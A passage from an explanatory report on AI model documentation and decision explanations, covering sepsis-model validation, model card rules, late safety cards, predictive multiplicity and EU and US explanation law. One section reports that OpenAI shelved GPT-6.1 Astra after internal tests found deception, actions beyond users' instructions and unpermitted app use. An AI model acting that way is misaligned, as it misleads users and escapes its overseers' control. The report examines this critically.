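Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version. The model did better than that at two sites and only slightly worse at Michigan, so this time the developer's figure was a reasonable guide. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

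Even so, a hospital could not have relied on Epic's figure alone. The threshold that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. The last column of the table shows patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count result. Epic advises against using the model's scores for such patients, and at Michigan they made up almost a third of all cases.

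All four systems in the study had tuned the model to local data, so the results do not show how it performs without tuning. The researchers also did not test whether the model saved lives.

Hospitals also have to know which version a document describes. *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that when a 2023 study criticised the model for missing more cases than other tools, Epic said the results did not reflect the updated version. That was a fair point about the version Epic was then promoting. But in August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version for live predictions and more than 100 were still using the old one.

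### The federal model card for clinical tools

In 2023, the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) adopted a rule that would have given buyers of such tools much of the information in a model card. ONC sets the criteria for certifying electronic record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so the criteria matter in practice even though certification is formally voluntary.

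The rule's documentation requirements took effect in January 2025. Developers of certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones: who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. ONC called the attributes an "AI model card", according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026).

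In December 2025, less than a year after the duties took effect, ONC proposed to drop them. The proposal, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC gave two reasons for ending the model card: nobody had demonstrated its clinical usefulness, and removal fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

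ONC issued the final rule on 26 October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that it was much milder than the proposal and removed only 14 criteria. But it still ended the model card requirement and the related risk management duties. The rule as a whole is expected to save $1.55 billion in compliance costs, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

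The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027. The source attributes will therefore no longer be federally required from around the end of 2026. Developers can still supply them voluntarily, and hospitals can still ask for them before signing a contract.

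ONC's argument about usefulness is partly right, since experiments on model cards have shown little benefit. But eleven months was a short time to look for a benefit in hospitals, and a lack of studies is weak evidence that the cards were useless. The sepsis case suggests a more specific criticism of the rule, which is that a developer could have filled in every attribute honestly, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and still led a hospital to greatly overestimate the tool. The attributes would have been most useful to a hospital with staff who could read them critically and run their own test. The editorial published with the 2021 study called on hospitals to support data scientists who could do this work.

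### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The sepsis model's documentation gave buyers the wrong impression. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's most capable model at the time, had no public safety documentation for its first three weeks.

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and labelled it experimental. In the announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) wrote that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Readers learned on the first day how capable Google thought the model was, but not what its safety tests had found. The commentator thezvi soon noted in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* that the model had no system card and that its release was rather widespread for an experiment.

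Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (9 April 2025) reported critics' view that Google had broken public commitments it made to the US government at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Both commitments were voluntary and predated California's disclosure law for frontier models, so Google faced no penalty.

Google said that it used experimental releases to gather feedback and would publish a card once the model was generally available. It also said that it had already completed safety tests, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, according to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*. Waiting has some logic, since a card for a model that is about to change will soon be out of date. But the experimental label cannot explain the whole gap, because an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was already generally available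 and had no card either, according to the same report. Google's latest card was then more than a year old.

Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The model was still a preview, so the card came out earlier than Google had said it would. In the card, Google promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate, regular reports on dangerous capabilities.

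One AI governance expert called the card "meager", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, while a Google spokesperson said that any suggestion of a broken commitment was "inaccurate". Dataconomy reports more specific complaints from two critics. Wildeford said that the card contained too little to verify whether Google was keeping its safety commitments. Thomas Woodside noted that Google had last published results of dangerous capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

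Whether Google broke its commitment depends partly on whether an experimental version counts as a release. The "experimental" label made little difference to someone deciding whether to use the model. Anyone could compare the dates to see that the public had access for 22 days without a card, and could read the card to judge how much it contained. But outsiders could not verify Google's claim that it had tested the model before release.

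The card also changed after publication. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) covers both the experimental model from March and a new preview from 6 May. A developer who adopted the model in April would need to check which of the two a result describes, much as a hospital with the old sepsis model would.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked of it without checking with them.

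OpenAI had much to lose by holding GPT-6.1 Astra back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and expected the new model to be much better at working without human help. An examiner could ask a lender for a case like this, in which poor test results changed a decision.

The public could verify very little of the story, however.

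| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| OpenAI did not release the model in September | Anyone could check |
| OpenAI had planned an October release and cancelled it | Wall Street Journal report, confirmed by OpenAI |
| The model was more deceptive and exceeded its instructions | Statements by Jain |
| It used apps without permission | Press accounts of internal tests |
| Its test scores, the pass mark and how far short it fell | OpenAI does not appear to have published these |

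In *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, Moon (2026) summarises a similar account from the New York Times. But both newspapers seem to have relied largely on people at OpenAI, so the second report adds little independent confirmation. Because system cards accompany releases, a model that a company withholds may never get one, which would leave the public knowing least about the models that did worst in tests.

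Without the pass mark, outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI applied a standard it had set beforehand or made a judgment after seeing the results. Either approach could be sensible here, but only a standard set beforehand would help anyone predict the next decision. A commercial motive may also have played a part, since customers would not want an assistant that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. Jain's account of a safety decision is plausible and compatible with that motive.

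*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. This objection is strong because OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. If OpenAI had released the model after the same results, the public might have learned about them only from what it chose to put in the system card.

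### How far three cases go

A single case is enough to prove that something can happen. These three prove that hundreds of hospitals can adopt a model whose documented accuracy does not hold for their patients, that a large company can release a leading model weeks before its safety documentation, and that poor test results can stop a launch.

These cases cannot show how common such gaps between documentation and events are, mainly because of how they were found. Researchers chose the sepsis model because so many hospitals used it, and journalists follow Google and OpenAI more closely than they follow a small vendor of hiring software. A hospital that finds a model as good as advertised has less reason to publish the result, and a company that releases a model after narrowly failing its own standard has a strong reason not to disclose the failure.

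The sepsis research comes closest to giving a rate, because several teams tested the same model at different hospitals, but it still concerns one product. To estimate how often documented accuracy fails to carry over, researchers would need to test a random sample of deployed models in the settings where people use them. Late documentation would be easier to count, because they could compare the release date of every major model with the date of its card. Decisions like OpenAI's would be much harder to count, since companies would have to disclose every model that failed an internal test, including the ones they released.

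## Why a description of a model does not explain one decision

Suppose every figure on the lender's card were correct and also held for its current applicants. The refused applicant still could not work out from the card why the lender turned her down. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A model card reports totals and averages over a set of test cases.
2. An individual explanation has to show how one person's inputs led to one output.
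3. Two models can have identical totals and averages but give that person different outputs, or the same output for different reasons.
4. A card that is true of both models therefore cannot explain which output she got, or why.

Most of this follows from the definitions of model cards and individual explanations, but the claim that models with identical cards can treat the same person differently needs proof.

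### Two models with the same card

On the 1,000 test applicants, version 3 of the lender's model makes 100 mistakes. It refuses 60 people who repaid and approves 40 who defaulted. Suppose the lender's data scientists train an alternative model with the same inputs, the same past loans and the same 8 percent threshold. It also makes 100 mistakes, with the same number of each kind in each group, but about different people.

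| Invented test results | Applicants | Version 3 wrong | Alternative wrong | Different decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 480 | 36 | 36 others | 72 |
| Group A, defaulted | 120 | 24 | 24 others | 48 |
| Group B, repaid | 320 | 24 | 24 others | 48 |
| Group B, defaulted | 80 | 16 | 16 others | 32 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 others | 200 |

Both models approve 468 people in group A and 312 in group B. Their accuracy, error rates and approval rates match in each group, and so do the confidence intervals, which depend only on the counts. The lender could use the same model card for both, changing only the version number. Yet 200 of the 1,000 applicants get different decisions from the two models. These include 120 repayers, of whom 60 are refused only by version 3 and 60 only by the alternative.

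Results for smaller groups would reduce this problem only slightly. If the card also divided applicants by age, a different set of decisions could still produce the same number of errors in every cell. A cell's error count determines the individual decisions only if the model got all of them right or all of them wrong. To determine every decision, the card might need a separate cell for each of the 1,000 applicants, which would make it a list of decisions. Even that list would not include the refused applicant, who applied after the test.

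Even a list of a model's decisions would not reveal the reasons for them. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) describes an example from earlier research in which two credit-scoring models make identical predictions, but one bases them on gender and the other on income and tax payments. If both models refused the same applicant, each refusal would need a different explanation.

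### How far two models can disagree

Twenty percent is the most that two models with the lender's error rate can disagree, and the reasoning applies to any pair of yes-or-no models. If both are right about an applicant, they agree. If both are wrong, they also agree, because there is only one wrong answer. So they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and both are wrong in a share b of cases, then

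disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − 2b.

When two models both have error rate e, they disagree on a share 2e − 2b of cases, where b is the share both get wrong. The maximum is 2e, reached when they share no mistakes. With an error rate of 10 percent, they can disagree on anything from 0 to 20 percent of cases, and the model card does not show where in that range they fall. If e is above one half, some mistakes must overlap, and the maximum becomes 2(1 − e).

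In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) prove a limit on how often the most accurate model can disagree with a slightly less accurate one. If the best model has error rate e and the other model's error rate is higher by at most ε, they disagree on at most a 2e + ε share of cases. Very simple models can reach this limit. In the paper's example, 100 data points form four clusters of 25, and each of four linear models gets a different cluster wrong. Every model has an error rate of 25 percent, and any two of them disagree on half the points.

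More people are affected when there are more models to choose from. If fourteen models all matched the lender's card and each was right 90 percent of the time, every one of the 1,000 applicants could still be misjudged by at least one of them.

These are only upper limits on how much models can disagree. Models trained on the same data usually share many mistakes, because some people are hard for any model to predict, such as a borrower with a perfect record who then loses her job. The actual amount of disagreement between real models has to be measured.

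### Measured disagreement

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models perform equally well overall but decide differently for particular people. Marx and colleagues measured it in eight US criminal justice datasets, seven about rearrest and one about missing a court date. One of the rearrest datasets came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The best linear model for it was wrong about a third of the time. Switching to a linear model that was one percentage point less accurate could change 17 percent of the predictions. For about 44 percent of people, at least one model within that margin gave a different prediction from the best model. Across the eight datasets, that share ranged from 4 to 53 percent.

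In a COMPAS dataset on violent rearrest, the choice of model could change the prediction for 72.9 percent of African-Americans, compared with 37.2 percent of white people.

These figures come from a deliberate search for models that disagreed. When the team trained 1,100 models by varying the settings of a standard method, the figures fell from 17 and 44 percent to 7 and 10 percent. The lower figures are probably closer to what a developer would find by chance, but they leave out many equally good models.

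In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) compared more than 2 million small decision trees on COMPAS data and found that 52 percent of people got conflicting predictions. They propose a "conflict ratio" for each person, which is the share of good models that disagree with the majority. If 30 of 100 good models would refuse an applicant and 70 would approve her, her ratio is 0.3. The maximum is 0.5, for an even split. A set of only 500 trees found conflicts for 48 percent of people, so a lender could estimate these ratios with fairly little computation. A ratio of zero is less conclusive, because a wider search might still find a good model that disagrees.

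Disagreement can also be much lower. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. Two models picked at random agreed on 91 percent of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the threshold. They also derive a limit on average disagreement within a set of models, which for a large set is about 2e(1 − e), where e is the error rate. The 9 percent disagreement they observed was far below this limit.

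One likely reason is that their models had to meet extra conditions, such as that a worse record could never lower someone's risk score. The competing models in the COMPAS studies had no such conditions, which left them more room to differ. A lender that imposed similar sensible conditions might find fewer conflicts, though it would have to measure them to know.

Direct evidence from lending is weaker. Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29 percent of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at the three credit bureaus. They attribute much of the gap to multiplicity, assuming that the bureaus have similar information and aims. But if the bureaus hold different records on the same person, their scores could differ even if they used the same model.

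Greater accuracy lowers the limit of 2e on how often two models can disagree, but Black and colleagues explain that complex models, which often gain accuracy by fitting finer patterns, are also more sensitive to arbitrary choices during training. Two complex models can therefore disagree more often than two simple ones, even if the complex models are more accurate.

### Explaining a decision and justifying the model

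Even though the alternative model exists, the lender's staff can in principle trace how version 3, the model they used, reached 11 percent. But the applicant could then ask why the lender chose version 3 over an equally accurate model that would have approved her. Black and colleagues argue that accuracy cannot justify that choice. They want developers to decide on further criteria, such as fairness between groups or reliance on features that people can change, and to document their reasons. If several models meet the criteria, a lender could take a majority vote among them or pick one at random.

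Singh and Castillo prefer to give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. On their test data, a single points model wrongly labelled 43 percent of the people who did not reoffend as likely to reoffend. The lowest-score policy reduced this to 28 percent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 percent. Similarly, a lender that approved every applicant whom at least one good model approved would wrongly refuse fewer people but have more defaults.

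Another option is to have people decide the cases on which the models disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, a 2025 study of medical models, reports that this approach eliminated measurable multiplicity. That result is partly true by construction, since the software handles only the cases on which the models agree. The approach also leaves the hardest cases to staff, who may disagree with each other too.

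### When the documentation is the rule itself

The four-step argument does not apply if the lender publishes the model itself as a complete rule, such as this invented points table.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | None: 0. One: 15. Two or more: 30. |
| Debt payments as a share of income | Under 20%: 0. From 20 to 40%: 10. Above 40%: 25. |
| Length of credit history | Three years or more: 0. Less: 10. |

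The lender refuses anyone with 40 points or more. An applicant with two missed payments, debt payments of 30 percent of her income and ten years of credit history has 30 + 10 + 0 = 40 points, so the lender refuses her. With one missed payment, she would have had 25 points and got the loan. If she actually made one of the two payments on time, she can see that an error in her file caused the refusal.

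This works only if the published rule is complete. She also needs to know how the lender defines each input and what other rules its software applies, such as the one that rejects people with less than a year at their current address. If loan officers can override the result, the table alone does not determine the decision.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for models like this in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Rudin argued that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. She also disputed the common belief that complex models are more accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as criminal or credit records. Multiplicity supports this second point, because a simple model may well be among the many that perform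 about equally well.

Results from Catalonia also support the view that interpretable models can be about as accurate as more complex ones. An outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi's model with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Singh and Castillo found that a points model had a balanced accuracy of 70.0 percent on the test data, compared with 70.7 percent for CatBoost. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for people who did and did not reoffend. Black and colleagues also cite research in which an interpretable model matched the accuracy of neural networks.

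One objection to simple models is that they are not always as accurate, and NIST warns that organisations may have to trade accuracy against interpretability. This is most likely with text, images and other data whose raw features mean little individually. A short points table could not interpret the text of a bank statement, for example. A lender might also object that publishing its rule would reveal a trade secret and help applicants game it. That worry is reasonable for inputs that people can change without becoming safer borrowers, such as the stated purpose of a loan, but much less so for missed payments.

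Simple models also leave open whether a decision is justified. Marx and colleagues compared only linear models, and Singh and Castillo compared only points models, yet the models in each study disagreed about many people. An applicant who can calculate her own score may still wonder why the lender chose those points. Even so, Rudin's case for simple models seems strong when a loan decision is based on a few numerical inputs. A lender that prefers a complex model should at least have tested a simple one.

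### Decision records and feature attributions

If the lender keeps its complex model, someone has to explain each decision separately, starting from the record of that decision. The refused applicant can use the record to check the inputs, and the lender can use it to repeat the calculation, provided it has kept version 3. The record should contain the inputs as the model received them, because the application form alone would not show if the lender's software had replaced a blank under "missed payments" with an average.

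The record does not show how the inputs produced her estimate of 11 percent. Feature attribution methods try to show this by dividing the output among the inputs, relative to a reference point. Suppose the reference is an applicant with an estimate of 5 percent, roughly the default rate among the test applicants whom version 3 approved. The refused applicant's estimate is 6 percentage points higher, and she differs from the reference by her low income, high debts and missed payments. Suppose also that low income adds 2 points, while high debts and missed payments add 4 points together but nothing separately.

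| Method | Low income | High debts | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the reference applicant one of her features at a time | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace one of her features at a time with the reference value | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Average the effects over every order of changing the features | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Depending on the method, low income is the only reason for her higher estimate, the least important reason, or one of three equally important reasons. All the calculations are correct, but they differ because the effect of her debts depends on whether she has missed payments. The averages in the last row are Shapley values, the basis of the popular SHAP method. Their advantage is that they add up to the full 6 points, but splitting the joint effect equally between debts and missed payments is a convention that does not come from the model.

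The reference point can change the explanation even more than the method does. Twenty percent of the test applicants defaulted, so the average estimate for all 1,000 should be about 20 percent if the model is well calibrated. Her estimate of 11 percent is better than that average, so her attributions would have to add up to minus 9 points. A list of her most important features might then contain only things in her favour, which would not explain why the lender refused her.

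### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. With either lower debts or no missed payments, the refused applicant's estimate would have been 7 percent and the lender would have approved her. A higher income alone would have reduced her estimate only to 9 percent, which would have sent her application to a loan officer. If the lender had told her that low income was the only reason, she might have spent a year looking for a better-paid job and still not have qualified for automatic approval.

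Counterfactuals are therefore often more useful to an applicant than attributions, but a decision usually has several, and the lender chooses which to report. Some describe changes that people cannot make, such as undoing a payment they missed last year. Black and colleagues suggest that developers could address this earlier by choosing, from equally accurate models, one that relies less on features people cannot change.

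*Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (2025) points out that methods for generating counterfactuals also traditionally assume a fixed model prediction. If the lender replaced version 3 with the alternative model, the applicant could pay off her debts as advised and still be rejected, even though the lender's card had not changed. The lender could make a business commitment to honour its advice for a year, but an explanation method cannot guarantee that.

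Multiplicity also gives developers some freedom to choose their explanations. Marx and colleagues note that in the COMPAS data, a developer could produce conflicting explanations for 44 percent of predictions by switching between models of nearly equal accuracy. Black and colleagues warn that a developer could keep the same predictions and look for a model whose reasons seem more acceptable. An accurate explanation of that model could still conceal why the developer chose it.

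### Explanations written by language models

Few applicants would want a table of attributions, so a lender might have a language model turn the numbers into a letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tests how well language models do this with SHAP values. Every model stated at least 90 percent of people's feature values correctly, but two small models were right about whether a feature counted for or against the person only 71 to 76 percent of the time. In 86 percent of errors of this kind, the text presented a favourable feature as a reason for the adverse decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this mistake with only 3 percent of favourable features.

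In a third of the cases from a dataset on student performance, all three of the most important features pointed towards a pass. In these cases, two of the language models wrongly described strengths as risks, apparently to make the explanation fit the adverse decision. The refused applicant could get a letter with the same error if the lender measured her attributions against the average of 20 percent. More capable models make far fewer of these errors, but a lender sending thousands of letters may prefer a cheaper model. The lender could at least use a program to check each letter against the attributions.

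Such a check is impossible when a language model makes the decision itself and then explains it, because there are no attributions to compare with the explanation. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that did not influence it. In one of its examples, a language model compares two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths, and favours the woman by 74 to 26 percent. If swapping the candidates' sexes changed the answer, an explanation that mentioned only their skills would be incomplete. A lender could run the same test by changing one detail of an application and asking the model again.

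*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that language models' explanations of their own answers help to predict how they behave. But it finds that some explanations are "highly misleading" and led every model that used them to a wrong prediction, and its results varied considerably between datasets. A bank could reasonably use such explanations to learn about a model's general behaviour, but they are a much weaker basis for telling one applicant why the bank refused her.

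### Prompts, retrieved documents and human judgement

In many systems, the decision depends on more than a model and a threshold. Suppose the lender's loan officers use a language model to summarise bank statements. The summary depends on the prompt (the instructions given to the model) and on the documents the software retrieves. If the software retrieves another customer's statement because the names match, the model might summarise it without error, and the officer might refuse the applicant because of someone else's debts. The language model's card would still be accurate, and attributions for the scoring model would not reveal the mistake.

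The decision record for such a system has to include the prompt, the retrieved documents, the model's output and what the officer did with it. Running the model again cannot replace storing the output, because language models can produce different outputs from the same prompt.

Human judgement can also weaken the connection between a model's output and the decision. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They trained two models with the same method and features on different years of data. For each applicant, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of the two models, chosen at random. The models gave different scores to 73.2 percent of applicants. Among these applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which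 is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

A small effect is still possible. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, and an effect at the top of that range would matter to these applicants, since only about 4 percent of them got in. But the officers clearly did not just follow the scores. The university provided the scores to help officers decide where to focus their attention, and never used them as a cut-off. Explaining a rejected applicant's score would therefore reveal little about why the applicant was rejected.

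A loan officer might refuse an application after the model estimates a 9 percent risk. Attributions for that estimate would explain why the application reached the officer, but only the officer can explain the refusal. A note written at the time is better evidence of the officer's reasons than one written after a complaint. When the software refuses people automatically, no officer can disregard an arbitrary score, and the choice between two equally good models can decide the outcome.

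### What a model card still gives an applicant

Model documentation still helps the refused applicant, mainly by showing her what to check. If the card lists existing debts and missed payments among the inputs, she knows which records to request and correct. She can also look for known weaknesses, such as the missing tests by age and length of credit history, which matter if she is young or new to borrowing.

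She can calculate that 27 percent of version 3's refusals on the test data were wrong, because 60 of the 220 people it refused had repaid their loans. This is a good reason to let her ask for a review.

The documentation would help the applicant more if it covered multiplicity. Marx and colleagues want developers to report multiplicity as they report test error. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend giving deployers a tool to measure the conflict ratio for every affected person, which they see as one way to meet the EU AI Act's accuracy requirements. Staff could then review the cases on which good models disagree. An applicant with a conflict ratio of 0.4 could reasonably object to a fully automated refusal.

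Finally, documentation can support a challenge to the system as a whole. If the card showed that, among applicants who would have repaid, version 3 refused one group twice as often as another, a consumer group could object. Its case would be stronger if it could point to an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, because the lender could not then claim that the gap was necessary for accuracy.

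## What courts and regulators accept as an explanation of a decision

An applicant who is refused credit first needs the reasons for her own refusal, whereas a consumer group can challenge the lender's model with statistics. EU and US law both entitle the applicant to some reasons. Court rulings and official guidance indicate what the lender has to tell her, though the legal minimum may be less than she would find useful.

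### A refused phone contract in Austria

In the leading EU case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer, whom the courts call CK, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

CK complained to the data protection authority. An Austrian court eventually found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least to justify properly why it could not. When CK tried to have that decision enforced, a second court was unsure what the company had to do, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which answered on 27 February 2025.

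According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her personal data it used and how. A general account of credit scoring would not do this. The court suggested that the company could give a counterfactual explanation, stating how far different data would have changed the result, but did not require this.

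Under the judgment, sending the person the algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because an explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The court wants the person to be able to understand the decision and challenge it, and a page of model coefficients would help few people do either. The invented points table is simple enough that the court might accept it, provided the lender also told the applicant how many points she got for each item.

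Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU ruled that a company that objects on this ground must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. Austria's data protection act had such a provision, which datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* identifies as Section 4(6).

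Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the financial services trade body about access rights in credit scoring. Later that year, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company about €492,000. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit, and the company had not adequately explained the rejections when the customers asked.

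### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR right that CK used applies to automated decisions, which raises a problem when a credit agency calculates a score and a lender acts on it. The agency can say that it made no decision, while the lender may not know how the agency calculated the score.

The CJEU decided *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved, in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. SCHUFA could then owe her an explanation, even though the lender had made the final choice.

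The lender's software automatically refused the hypothetical applicant with an estimate of 11 percent, so her refusal was clearly an automated decision. An applicant with an estimate of 9 percent goes to a loan officer, and whether the officer's decision counts as automated depends on how much weight the officer gives the estimate. It probably counts if officers nearly always refuse at 9 percent. The decisions in the university admissions experiment probably would not count, because a higher score had little or no effect on an applicant's chances.

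### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains a separate right that can apply even when a person makes the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* sets three main conditions:

- A deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree.
- The person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

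She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. If the second bank used the first lender's system to refuse her, the second bank would have to explain the decision, although it might need the developer's help.

A lender could not avoid this duty just by adding a loan officer to the process. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that, under draft Commission guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

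Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 therefore matters only when someone has no right to an explanation under the GDPR. It may matter even less in lending, because the EU's revised consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to an explanation whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data. The applicant with the 9 percent estimate could probably use that right. Article 86 is likely to be more useful in areas such as hiring, where software ranks candidates and a manager chooses among them.

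How much detail Article 86 requires is also uncertain. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses from Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs, notes that the article contains no detailed instructions on how to comply. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for explanations that let people challenge decisions effectively. That would bring Article 86 close to the standard in the Dun & Bradstreet case, but the article's wording is looser. A deployer might argue that "the system estimated your risk and an officer confirmed the refusal" describes the system's role well enough, but it would be harder to argue that this covers the main elements of the decision.

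### Whether Article 86 already applies

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's amending regulation postpones the high-risk rules in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable.

A request made now might fail. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to 2 December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the EU could have postponed the article but did not. Both readings are arguable, and no court appears to have settled the question by early December 2026.

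A second difficulty is that the Act exempts "operators" of systems already in use if the design stays unchanged. Its definition of operators includes deployers, so the exemption seems to apply to explanations as well as paperwork. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, warns that the delay encourages providers to put systems on the market before the deadline. If the lender kept version 3 unchanged, its applicants might never be able to use Article 86. They would still have their rights under the GDPR, which do not depend on when a system entered service.

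### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, has required US lenders to give reasons when they refuse an application. The duty applies whether or not the applicant suspects discrimination. Lenders normally have 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the result. If they refuse, they must send an adverse action notice that either includes the reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them.

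Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender may not say only that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be the actual ones, even if the applicant would not see their connection with credit risk. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. If the hypothetical lender's software rejected someone for having spent less than a year at her current address, the lender would have to give that reason in the notice, even if no document about the model mentions the rule.

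The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose which reasons to give for a refusal based on a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's result on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. In the invented points table, more points are worse, and the lender refuses anyone with 40 or more. The applicant had two missed payments and spent 30 percent of her income on debt. The averages below are also invented.

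| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Difference | Average, all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 30 | 10 | +20 | 9 | +21 |
| Debt payments | 10 | 15 | −5 | 7 | +3 |
| Length of credit history | 0 | 10 | −10 | 4 | −4 |
| Total | 40 | 35 | +5 | 20 | +20 |

Missed payments are the only factor that counts against her under the first method, while debt payments also count slightly against her under the second. Yet if she had spent less than 20 percent of her income on debt, she would have had 30 points and got the loan. A notice that used the first method would be lawful, because US law requires the lender to state what counted against her, but it would not mention the change she could most easily make.

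### The bureau's circulars on complex models

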